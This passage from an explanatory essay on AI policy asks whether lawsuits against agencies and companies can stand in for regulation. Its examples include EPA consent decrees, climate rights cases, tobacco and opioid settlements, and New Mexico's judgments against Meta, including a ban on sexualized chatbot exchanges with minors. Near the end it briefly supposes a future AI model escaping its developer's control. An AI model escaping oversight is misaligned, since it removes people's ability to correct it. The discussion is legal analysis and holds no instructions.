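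Under the agreement, EPA also no longer had to work out a safe dose for most of the pollutants, which it had been unable to do. Instead, it would determine how far each industry could cut its discharges with the best technology it could afford. EPA's lawyer told Flannery that this approach gave companies three years to comply instead of one, let them see the whole cost at once, and allowed the agency to take that cost into account.

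Many companies opposed the deal, arguing that it settled which pollutants and industries EPA would regulate before they had a chance to comment. Flannery replied that EPA had promised only to start the rulemaking process. It could still drop a pollutant or an industry if it found regulation unnecessary, and companies could challenge each final rule on appeal. He had also made the parties rewrite a draft that would have required him to review EPA's judgments for years. Under the final version, he checked only whether the agency was carrying out the agreement in good faith.

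An appeals court later told Judge Flannery to consider whether the decree took away discretion that Congress had given EPA. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Gorsuch* (1982), he held that the decree did not, because it set out a process and left the results to the agency. He also pointed out that EPA had helped write the decree and could ask him to change it. EPA had originally argued that all of this regulation was optional, so its consent gave the environmental groups a commitment that a judge following *Norton* might not have been able to impose after a trial.

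In 1977 Congress added the pollutant list to the Clean Water Act through amendments that Senator Edmund Muskie said were "specifically designed to codify" Flannery's decision. EPA still fell behind schedule. In 1978 the environmental groups asked Flannery to hold the agency's head in contempt, and the two sides settled by agreeing on changes to the decree. The deadline for the rules eventually moved to June 1984, according to EPA's history of the program. Another decree in 1992 committed the agency to 19 more rules and kept it working to court schedules for 11 years.

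Houck judged that the rules had begun to force large cuts in discharges of more than 100 highly toxic compounds. But many of the rules were weaker than they could have been. EPA dropped a proposal that would have reduced toxic discharges from oil refineries by 52%. It also relaxed its plan for makers of organic chemicals and plastics after a joint study with their trade association, although about a quarter of that industry already discharged nothing. The decree could not prevent this because it left the content of the rules to EPA. The decree also narrowed the agency's attention. In Houck's words, EPA did what a court had ordered "and not a great deal more", working hard through the 1980s only on the industries and chemicals that the decree covered.

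EPA removed three chemicals from the list in 1981, and neither EPA nor Congress has updated it since. It still contains pesticides that nobody has made in the United States for many years, according to EPA's *Toxic and Priority Pollutants Under the Clean Water Act*. Regulators can and do consider pollutants that aren't on it. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would go out of date far sooner.

### Greenhouse gases and the limits of a court victory

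Plaintiffs can also try to bring a new danger under an old statute. In 1999 a group of private organizations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that the agency judged to contribute to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Act did not mention climate policy for cars or set a deadline for it. EPA refused in 2003, saying that it had no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise anyway, because the science was uncertain and the president preferred voluntary programs and diplomacy.

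In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that EPA could not refuse to regulate them for reasons unrelated to whether they endanger the public. EPA had to decide whether they do, or give a reasonable explanation of why it could not decide. The Court did not say what EPA should conclude. It also held that courts can review an agency's refusal to write a rule, although they do not ordinarily review a refusal to prosecute a particular violator.

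The ruling did not produce regulation immediately. EPA emailed a draft finding of danger to the White House in December 2007, but *The New York Times* reported the following year that officials there had declined to open the message. After a change of president, EPA issued its "endangerment finding" in December 2009, and the first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that because the Act covered these gases, judges could not cap power companies' emissions themselves under federal common law.

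EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in July 2025 and did so in February 2026. It also weakened its standards for vehicles and began doing the same for power plants, according to *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that is suing over the repeal. EPA's main legal argument is that this part of the Act does not cover global climate change, but it also argues that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. In 2007, when disputing Massachusetts's right to sue, EPA said that cutting American car emissions would make no real difference. The Court replied that agencies usually deal with very large problems a step at a time.

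Opponents filed the first challenge within a week of the repeal of the endangerment finding, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). In June, environmental and health groups sued over the procedure EPA had used (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On July 29, about 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, asked the appeals court to pause the case for 30 days and make EPA redo part of its analysis, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). Menton, a blogger who opposes the finding, accuses them of stalling until a new president takes office. By mid-August the court had not scheduled the main written arguments, according to a post of the same title on Watts Up With That? (2026), a website that shares his view.

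The 2007 ruling still matters because EPA must defend the repeal in court with reasons based on the statute. But it forced the agency only to make a reasoned decision. Turning that decision into regulation required a willing administration, and a later administration withdrew it after sixteen years.

The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* asked for much more, with no statute to support their claim. In 2015 these twenty-one young people sued the federal government, claiming a constitutional right to a climate system that can sustain human life. They wanted a judge to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the case two to one. The majority accepted that the government had promoted fossil fuels while knowing the danger, but held that federal judges could not order, design or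 supervise such a plan, because it would require many complex policy decisions and decades of oversight.

Judge Josephine Staton answered in dissent that courts had supervised reforms of that length before, in schools and prisons. Those reforms are comparable in duration, but a prison judge oversees a defined institution and can borrow professional standards, whereas a plan to end fossil fuel emissions would affect transport, farming, housing and almost everything else. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

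### Courts that rely on rights

The Dutch courts accepted a narrower climate claim, in which the environmental foundation Urgenda requested a specific emissions target rather than a plan. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. It held that the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights require the state to protect people from a known and serious danger.

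The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described cuts of 25% to 40% by 2020 for developed countries, and the Dutch government had once planned a cut of 30% before lowering its target. The court chose 25%, the bottom of the panel's range, and let the politicians decide how to reach it. The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam ahead of schedule and restricted others.

The Netherlands barely met the target. An early estimate put the 2020 cut slightly below 25%, but the final figure was slightly above. The pandemic and a mild winter helped, and emissions rose again in 2021. The order probably sped up some closures and spending, but it cannot be credited with the whole reduction.

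In 2015 Ashgar Leghari, a farmer, sued Pakistan's government for failing to carry out its climate policy. Judge Syed Mansoor Ali Shah of the Lahore High Court found that the delay violated citizens' fundamental rights, including the right to life. He told ministries to name officials responsible for the policy and created a commission of officials and outside experts to speed up the work. In 2018 the commission reported that the government had completed about two thirds of the priority actions, and the judge replaced it with a smaller standing committee. The commission was reporting on progress it was responsible for producing, and completing those actions does not establish that anyone is safer from floods. The judge had an official policy to enforce, but in *Norton* the US Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's published plan as a binding promise.

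India's Supreme Court went furthest into technical detail. In 1985 M.C. Mehta, a lawyer, petitioned the court over Delhi's air, relying on the constitutional right to life. In July 1998 the court ordered the city's whole bus fleet to switch from diesel to compressed natural gas by the end of March 2001. An expert authority that the government had set up at the court's direction had recommended the change. Operators missed the deadline, partly because gas and filling stations were in short supply. A separate government committee advised setting emission limits and letting operators choose their fuel. The judges rejected that advice in April 2002 and imposed daily fines for diesel buses that stayed on the road. The city's diesel buses were gone by the end of that year.

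In *The Impact of Delhi's CNG Program on Air Quality* (2007), the economists Urvashi Narain and Alan Krupnick used pollution readings from before and after the switch to compressed natural gas, and tried to separate its effect from those of weather and other policies. Converting the buses appeared to reduce fine dust, carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide. But converting the city's three-wheeled taxis, many of which received poor gas engines, appeared to increase dust and nitrogen dioxide. Growth in the number of vehicles, including diesel cars, then offset part of the gain. The buses were converted as the court ordered and became cleaner, but Delhi's air is still among the worst of any large city.

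Brazil's constitution lets people go to court when the lack of a law prevents them from exercising a constitutional right. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Federal Court applied the private sector's strike rules to public employees because Congress had never passed the law on public-sector strikes that the constitution called for.

The same court wrote temporary rules for internet platforms in June 2025. Under a 2014 statute, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. The judges held, by eight votes to three, that this did too little to protect people's rights. Until Congress passes a new law, platforms can be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they leave it up after a complaint, though liability for defamation still requires a court order. They are presumed responsible for illegal paid advertisements and for content spread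 by bot networks. They must also act against certain very serious material, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to suicide, and are liable if they systematically fail to do so. The court also required platforms to publish transparency reports and keep a representative in Brazil.

This is closer to legislation than anything in *Urgenda*. The judges addressed companies directly, without waiting for an agency. But they had a statute to work from, and they were narrowing a protection that Congress had given platforms. A court setting safety rules for AI developers without such a statute would have to write many more of them itself.

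### What a plaintiff could compel on AI

US agencies already have some duties related to AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI, and the office took more than three years. A plaintiff with standing could sue over a missed deadline like that, because it is specific enough to satisfy *Norton*. The federal car safety agency has 120 days to grant or deny a petition for a new safety standard, so someone could petition for a rule on automated driving and sue if the agency failed to answer, though the agency could still deny the petition. These duties concern government software and cars, and none would require a frontier developer to test a model.

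Agencies can mostly choose whether to use their broader powers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue an AI company for deceiving consumers, but courts will rarely make it bring a case. Executive Order 14409 set an August deadline for the voluntary framework on frontier models, but presidents routinely add a clause to their orders saying that nobody can enforce them in court. Plaintiffs could copy the strategy of *Massachusetts* and petition an agency to treat AI models as products covered by an older safety law. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance. Regulating the most valuable companies in the world under a law written for household appliances would probably raise such a question.

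This helps explain why four advocacy groups sued developers and not the government when they tried to stop the development of new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups sued five developers in November 2026.

The answer is different when lawmakers have set a deadline. In 2020 California voters approved a privacy law that required a new state agency to write several sets of rules by July 2022, including rules on automated decisions about consumers. The agency did not finish those rules until 2025. The state's chamber of commerce sued over the delay, mainly to postpone enforcement against businesses. California's 2025 law on frontier models also requires the state's emergency services office to create a way to report serious AI incidents. If the office had failed to do so, a plaintiff could have asked a state court to order it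 to act, but the order would have produced a reporting system, not a safety standard.

The wording of any future federal law will therefore matter a great deal. The Senate negotiators who wanted a federal power to block unsafe models could write that an agency "may" use it, which would leave plaintiffs almost nothing to enforce. If Congress instead wrote that the agency "shall" issue testing rules within a year, almost any delay would invite a lawsuit. The Flannery decree suggests what those rules could contain. Nobody can yet say how much risk from a model is safe, just as EPA could not say how much of a chemical was. But an agency could find out which precautions the most careful developers take and require the others to match them. Such rules could still end up weaker than intended, since by Houck's account EPA repeatedly settled for less than the best plants were already doing.

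European plaintiffs can point to more duties written into law. The AI Act sets the European Commission, the EU's executive, a series of tasks with deadlines, and the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. EU courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. They did so in 2015, in a case Sweden brought over late criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Member states and EU institutions can bring these cases fairly easily, but private citizens usually cannot.

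Human rights law could fill some gaps where no statute exists. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a garbage dump. It held that the right to life requires governments to regulate dangerous activities, public or private, including how they are licensed and supervised. In 2024 it found that Switzerland had violated its citizens' rights by failing to adopt adequate climate rules. A lawyer could argue that building a highly capable AI system is also a dangerous activity.

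The argument is plausible, but the evidence would be harder to supply. Experts had warned the Turkish authorities of the risk two years before the explosion, and the Swiss case rested on decades of agreed climate science. Experts on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and there is no accepted target equivalent to the 25% emissions cut in Urgenda. Governments also have wide freedom to choose their methods under these rulings, and an EU member could cite the AI Act as evidence that it had acted. A claim about a harm that has already occurred, such as payments wrongly cut off by a welfare algorithm, would be much easier to prove.

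Brazil gives litigants an unusually direct way to challenge a failure to regulate, because its constitution promises workers protection from automation "as provided by law". In 2022 the prosecutor general asked the Supreme Federal Court to declare that Congress had failed to pass that law. The case concerns jobs rather than dangerous models, and it depends on a written constitutional duty to legislate about automation, which very few countries have.

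Recent attempts to get Indian courts to order AI rules have failed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court closed a petition from Aarati Sah, a lawyer who wanted the government to license tools that generate synthetic images, audio and video. Lawyers for Meta told the judges that the government had already published draft rules, and the judges decided that intervention was "not warranted at this stage", according to The Law Advice's *Supreme Court Closes PIL On AI Misuse*. The government issued final rules in February 2026, which cover labeling and removing such content but do not require the tools to be licensed.

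A day after closing Sah's case, the court refused a petition to regulate the use of AI in the judiciary, saying it could handle the problem administratively, as PTI reported in *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary* (2025). The court published draft regulations for the courts the following June, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Seeking suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public on draft Regulations* (2026). The judges controlled the courts, so they could write the rules without ordering anyone else to act.

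The broadest petition reached the court in August 2026. In it, advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami asked the judges to have an expert committee write binding rules for the government's own use of high-risk AI in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation. He also asked for a public list of those systems, and bias audits within six weeks. The Free Press Journal reported that the judges told him, "We are not the experts," and asked the government to consider his suggestions.

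The same court had acted despite its lack of expertise in the Delhi bus case, where it set up a source of expert advice and then overruled a rival committee. But those judges had been hearing evidence about Delhi's air for more than a decade before they ordered the change of fuel. They could measure the pollution, and the replacement engines already existed. Goswami asked for rules on government AI in general, rather than starting with one faulty system and the people it had harmed, and he did so when the judges could still send him back to the ministries. He also made a more modest request for a list of the systems in use, which might have given a later plaintiff the facts for a narrower case.

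## Can lawsuits against an industry take the place of regulation?

When lawmakers and agencies do nothing, a government can sue the companies. American states did this to cigarette makers in the 1990s, to opioid companies in the 2010s and to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in the 2020s. The suits brought in very large sums, exposed internal documents and changed how the companies sold or presented their products, but changed the products themselves much less. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms were harming the state's children but refused to order changes to the design of the algorithms that choose what those children see.

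### Tobacco and opioids

For forty years, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost, often because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies to recover the public money it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Mississippi and three others settled separately. In November 1998 the remaining 46 states, along with the District of Columbia and five territories, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers.

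The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years, and further payments after that. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards, bus advertisements and branded clothing. They also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying arm, and opened millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

The tobacco settlement did not tell the states how to spend the money. GAO found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30% of it into health care and 23% into filling budget gaps. Only 3.5% went to tobacco control. Some states sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave them a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

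The share of American high school students who smoked fell from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though states were also raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors. The settlement probably helped most by making cigarettes more expensive. The companies passed the cost on to smokers, adding 45 cents a pack within days of signing. The economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon (2004) estimated that the higher prices had cut smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by about 13% by 2002. The settlement also paid for a foundation that ran anti-smoking advertisements aimed at teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) credited the advertisements with about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

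The advertising limits in the 1998 tobacco settlement look less effective. By the Federal Trade Commission's count, cigarette companies more than doubled their marketing spending between 1998 and 2003, to about $15 billion, mostly through price discounts that the settlement allowed. The settlement also did not change cigarettes themselves, and federal regulators could not set standards for what goes into them until Congress passed a statute in 2009.

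Dan Polster, a federal judge in Ohio, oversaw thousands of suits by cities, counties and tribes against companies that made or sold prescription opioids. At a hearing in January 2018 he told the lawyers that the other branches of government had "punted" and that he wanted to do something about the crisis, and he pressed both sides to settle. Settlements across the country have since passed $50 billion. Most of them require governments to spend the bulk of the money on addiction, because the lawyers remembered what had happened to the tobacco payments. The three largest distributors also agreed to pool their data on pharmacies' orders, so that a pharmacy can't hide a suspicious total by buying from several of them. Plaintiffs had less success when judges had to decide the law. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and in 2024 Ohio's supreme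 court rejected the legal theory behind Polster's own order that three pharmacy chains pay $650 million. The money also arrived late. Opioid prescribing had peaked in 2012, and by the time of the big settlements most of the deaths came from illegal fentanyl, which none of the defendants sold.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. He claimed that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by deceiving the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and that the platforms were a public nuisance. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators from the New Mexico Department of Justice, explains that the state challenged Meta's own statements and design choices rather than suing it as a publisher of other people's posts, because Section 230 protects publishers.

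A jury heard the deception claims first. On March 24, 2026, after a seven-week trial, it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The violation count was an estimate of how many minors in New Mexico had used the platforms but would not have done so if they had been properly informed of the risks.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim in May without a jury. He ruled for the state on August 6 in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). His reasoning depends on a comparison that Meta's lawyers had offered. They argued that if a factory pollutes the air, a court can make it stop polluting and clean up the damage, but can't close the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid agreed and applied the comparison to Meta. He treated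 the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as pollution that had spread into the state's schools, hospitals and police work.

The evidence on exploitation came largely from Meta's files. In an internal test in June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

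The evidence on mental health was more open to dispute. Zachary Ward, one of the state's experts, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils and the medical literature to estimate that 21% of 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts answered that research has not definitively established that social media causes such problems. Biedscheid thought they had looked at too little of the evidence. Ward's figure deserves some caution, because unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, and a survey records only some of the other factors that could explain the link. The figure also covers every platform, not just Meta's. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram, and the state's own witness said that criminals who extort teenagers over nude images mostly do it on Snapchat.

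Meta argued that it should not be held responsible for harm from other companies and other causes. Biedscheid followed a California ruling against makers of lead paint, under which a company is liable if it was a substantial factor in creating a nuisance, even if others contributed. He took the other companies into account later, when he set the amount Meta had to pay.

Biedscheid also rejected Meta's defense under Section 230, holding that the state was blaming Meta for the effects of its own designs and not for what users had posted. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, this was the first judgment to reject Meta's use of that defense. But Biedscheid found no binding precedent on the question and relied on rulings from Nevada and two federal appeals courts, so New Mexico's appeals courts are free to disagree with him.

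### What the judge granted and refused

New Mexico sought $3.7 billion from Meta and a long list of changes to its platforms. MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority* reports that Meta argued such a remedy exceeded the court's authority. The company had already warned that it would have to leave the state if the court ordered age verification, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). Judge Biedscheid granted part of the state's request.

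| What the state sought | What the judge did | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion, with a treatment plan lasting 15 years | Ordered $567 million, to be spent within five years | A longer plan would treat harms that don't exist yet, and other companies share the blame |
| Strict age verification | Ordered the weaker checks that Meta had proposed | A federal privacy law limits what companies may collect from children, and only one company was in court |
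| Changes to the design of recommendation algorithms | Refused | The requests were vague, would interfere too much with the business and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 |
| Limits on infinite scroll and autoplay | Refused | Rivals would keep these features, and the same two laws might forbid the order |
| Curbs on other addictive features | Ordered no notifications at night or in school hours, hidden "like" counts by default, and a limit of 90 hours a month for minors | Notifications and "like" counts have the least to do with content |
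| Protection from adult strangers | Barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to, and barred those adults from messaging them | Recommended connections between adults and teenagers do the most harm |
| Protection from sexualized AI chatbots | Banned romantic or sexual exchanges with minors, and adults' exchanges about minors | Meta should have expected people to misuse the chatbots |
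| Warnings and education | Ordered regular on-screen notices and a public campaign, both subject to the state's approval | The jury had found that Meta misled the public |
| An end to encrypted messaging | Refused for Facebook and WhatsApp, but told Meta not to bring encryption back to Instagram | Few New Mexico teenagers use Facebook, and encryption protects people's privacy |
| An outside child safety monitor | Refused, and ordered Meta to file public reports twice a year | The monitor would have set the standards as well as checking them |

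Section 230 had not stopped the suit, but it limited the remedy. Biedscheid sorted features by how closely they affect the way users see other people's posts. A notification can arrive when the app is closed, and Meta adds the "like" count to a post. Infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations all determine which posts a user sees and how. He agreed with the state that these three help make the platforms addictive, but he still left them alone. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley calls this disappointing because those features contribute so much to problematic use. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives, says in the same article that it isn't clear which features do the most damage. If tested one at a time, each would probably show a weaker effect than the combination.

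The judge declined to tell Meta what its recommendation system should aim for, but he did forbid the company from showing a child's account to an adult stranger. Meta's engineers have to work out how to prevent it. The chatbot ban works the same way. This kind of rule is easier for a judge to oversee than a redesign, because he needs to know only whether the forbidden result is still happening.

Biedscheid's other main reason for restraint was competition. He could give orders to Meta but not to TikTok or YouTube, and he expected teenagers to move to those apps if he made Meta's much less convenient. Returning to his factory comparison, he reasoned that serious obstacles at sign-up might amount to closing the factory, and that the state's demands on algorithms resembled putting it into receivership. Receivership is normally a last resort, and Meta was a profitable company facing its first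 order.

In deciding on age checks, Judge Biedscheid relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which restricts collecting data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission had announced in early 2026 that it would not enforce the act against some companies that collect data only to find out a user's age. Biedscheid replied that the commission could reverse that policy and that the rule itself had not changed. He adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient", and wrote that the real solution lay with legislators and regulators. Torrez told the public radio station KANW (2026) that the judge had misapplied federal law, though he agreed that the next steps had to come from outside the courts. His office is now asking New Mexico's legislature to require age verification.

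Biedscheid had warned the state that he would not go as far as it wanted. As the trial ended, he told the lawyers that he was "not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one", repeating reservations he had voiced at the start, according to News From The States. In a better-known but less well documented version of the remark, he said he was "not the easiest sell" on becoming "a one person legislature". That version appears in an article on techyes, a website that reposts news.

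### Who checks whether Meta complies

Without a monitor, the state depends heavily on Meta's own reports. Biedscheid wanted requirements specific enough for anyone to tell whether Meta had met them, and some of them are that specific. For example, a state official can open a teenager's account at 11 p.m. and see whether notifications arrive.

Other requirements are much harder to check. The state had asked that Meta detect 99% of new child sexual abuse images, according to techyes. Biedscheid instead ordered Meta to improve its detection rate by at least 5% over five years. Meta will supply both the baseline and the evidence of progress, because nobody outside the company can easily count the images it fails to detect. Prison officials in the crowding cases learned to satisfy this kind of measure on paper. Biedscheid can still appoint a monitor or special master for a particular requirement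 if disputes over it keep coming back to him.

The order also requires less of Meta than the length of the list suggests. Biedscheid wrote that on addictive features he was largely adopting the company's own proposals, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that some of the restrictions match changes Meta had already made. The limit of ninety hours a month, or three hours a day, will probably affect only the heaviest users. But Biedscheid also observed that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case, and he barred it from weakening them for five years without his permission or the state's. Some of what the lawsuit achieved therefore happened before the judgment.

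The money was unlikely to change the company's behavior by itself. The two awards total $942 million, while the company's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that investors seemed unconcerned by the August ruling. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million is for screening children. This will help some children, but it pays for harm that has already happened.

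Meta said after the ruling that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would appeal. It had not done so by August 26, according to Searchlight New Mexico, although such appeals are typically due within 30 days. Its lawyers had asked Biedscheid to let it post a $1.8 billion bond, which would stop the state from collecting the money during the appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends, so the company can't shorten its obligations by prolonging the case.

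### The settlement with 52 attorneys general

In a separate effort against Meta, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. New Mexico and Florida were the only states that did not join. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, as Varsha Bansal and Justin Hendrix report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

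The federal judge questioned the lawyers about the details of the deal for 29 states and approved it the day it became public, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The deal is a consent judgment, and most of its obligations last ten years, twice as long as New Mexico's, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

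Teenagers in the participating states will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access to their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the settings. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and a requirement that Meta answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement goes somewhat further than Biedscheid did on the features he refused to restrict. Teenagers will be able to choose a non-personalized feed and switch off autoplay, and parents can make either choice for them. But the personalized feed remains the default, and the advocacy group Fairplay complained in Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026) that the algorithms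 that connect children to predators will stay on.

The parties also found a way around the children's privacy law that had stopped Biedscheid. Meta has to build a model that identifies users under 13, and it needs data about children to train that model. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, the attorneys general waived their child-privacy claims over that data, and Meta's duty to build the model depends on that waiver. A state can give up its claims in a negotiation to get something it wants more, but a judge can't waive them on its behalf.

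The settlement also provides the outside oversight that New Mexico could not get. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. Otherwise the auditor's recommendations do not bind the company. Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key but imperfect part of the deal (Swift, 2026, *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*).

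The audits have two weaknesses. The public will see summaries, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports themselves confidential. The audits also last only five years, according to the privacy group EPIC, so for the second half of the decade nobody outside Meta will be able to check as closely whether it is keeping its promises.

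Torrez maintains that New Mexico did better by going to trial. His office told Searchlight New Mexico that the state had won more than eight times as much per person as it would have received in the settlement. That is about right, since the judgment comes to roughly $440 per resident, compared with about $55 elsewhere. But Meta intends to appeal the judgment, while it has agreed to pay the settlement. Torrez's office also calls New Mexico's terms much stronger, citing the chatbot ban, the limits on private messages from adults and the duties to help the police. The Wisconsin Department of Justice, which took part in the settlement, describes the settlement's changes as more significant than any a court had ordered.

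Each side is right about some of the terms. New Mexico has firmer rules on contact with adults and on chatbots, while the other states have a tighter time limit, a nightly block, an auditor and a longer period. New Mexico may get some of the settlement's changes anyway. One of its lawyers told legislators that Meta would find it hard to run a different version of the apps for a single state. Before the May trial, Meta itself complained that the state's demands would force "a different Instagram to exist in New Mexico" (Salvatore, 2026, *What To Watch For As Meta Stares Down NM Injunction Trial*).

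### The $25 billion penalty

In October a different New Mexico judge imposed a far larger sum on Meta, in a case about privacy rather than child safety. A jury had found that Facebook misled users for more than eleven years about how it handled their data, misinformation and hate speech. It counted nearly 44 million violations of the Unfair Practices Act, the law behind the March verdict. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was almost $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew thought the violations deserved the maximum but reduced the total to $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta owes 15% annual interest until it pays.

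The penalty is more than 40% of what Meta earned in 2025, so the threat of one like it could influence even a very rich company. But court-made penalties can also be erratic. Earlier in the year, Meta settled with 46 states and two territories for a total of $459 million. Meta had asked Mathew to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion. Its lawyer argued that the state had not shown that a single New Mexican saw or relied on the statements, and that a huge penalty would violate constitutional limits on fines. Torrez says the company has signaled that it will appeal, which he thinks could take three or four years.

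Mathew asked the lawyers for more argument before deciding whether to appoint the independent monitor that the state wants. He could set the penalty by multiplying violations and reducing the product to a figure he thought reasonable, but supervising how Facebook handles personal data would require him to decide what good practice is and keep checking that Facebook follows it.

### Rivals, and risks that have not happened yet

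A lawsuit usually binds only the companies that are in it, whereas a regulation binds a whole industry. The tobacco settlement, which seemed to replace legislation, depended on state laws to reach the companies that had not signed. The big manufacturers could reduce their payments to the states if they lost customers to these smaller companies, but a state could protect its share by passing a law that made the smaller companies set money aside too. All 46 states in the settlement passed one.

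Meta's settlement uses money for the same purpose. The company puts the total at about $18 billion, slightly more than the $17.1 billion in most reports, and says that about $5.3 billion of it depends on TikTok and YouTube. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the two rivals must adopt a one-hour daily limit, a nightly block and age checks, and each must pay a matching amount. If they accept similar terms, Meta's own limit drops from two hours to one and its nightly block grows to nine hours. Meta says this is because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, and Biedscheid expected the same, but Meta would also benefit commercially if its rivals had to accept restrictions it had already agreed to. The arrangement gives the attorneys general a financial incentive, worth several billion dollars, to pursue TikTok and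 YouTube next.

Frontier AI developers compete at least as hard as social media companies do. If plaintiffs asked a judge to slow down or restrict one developer's models, the developer would argue that customers would switch to another's within days, and Biedscheid's order is a precedent for taking that argument seriously. The advocacy groups partly answered it in November 2026 by suing five developers together, but customers could still switch to developers outside the suit, including those whose models anyone can download.

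The New Mexico order already contains one rule for AI. Biedscheid imposed the chatbot ban in three short paragraphs without discussing the First Amendment or Section 230, although both had worried him when he considered Meta's feeds. This may be because a chatbot's messages come from the company's own system rather than from another user. Judges may therefore be willing to ban particular harmful behavior by an AI product, especially toward children, well before they will tell a developer how to train a model.

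The law of public nuisance is harder to use against the gravest AI risks. A New Mexico court can issue an injunction against future harm only if the harm is "highly probable". If the danger is uncertain, the plaintiff may have to wait until the harm occurs and then sue for damages. Torrez could meet this standard because children had already been hurt, and Meta's employees had written down how. Someone might think it intolerable to run a 5% risk that a future model will help terrorists build a weapon or will escape its developer's control. A regulator could write rules against a risk of that size, as nuclear regulators do, but a judge using the test that Biedscheid applied would have to refuse an injunction.

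## Does liability for harm make AI developers more careful?

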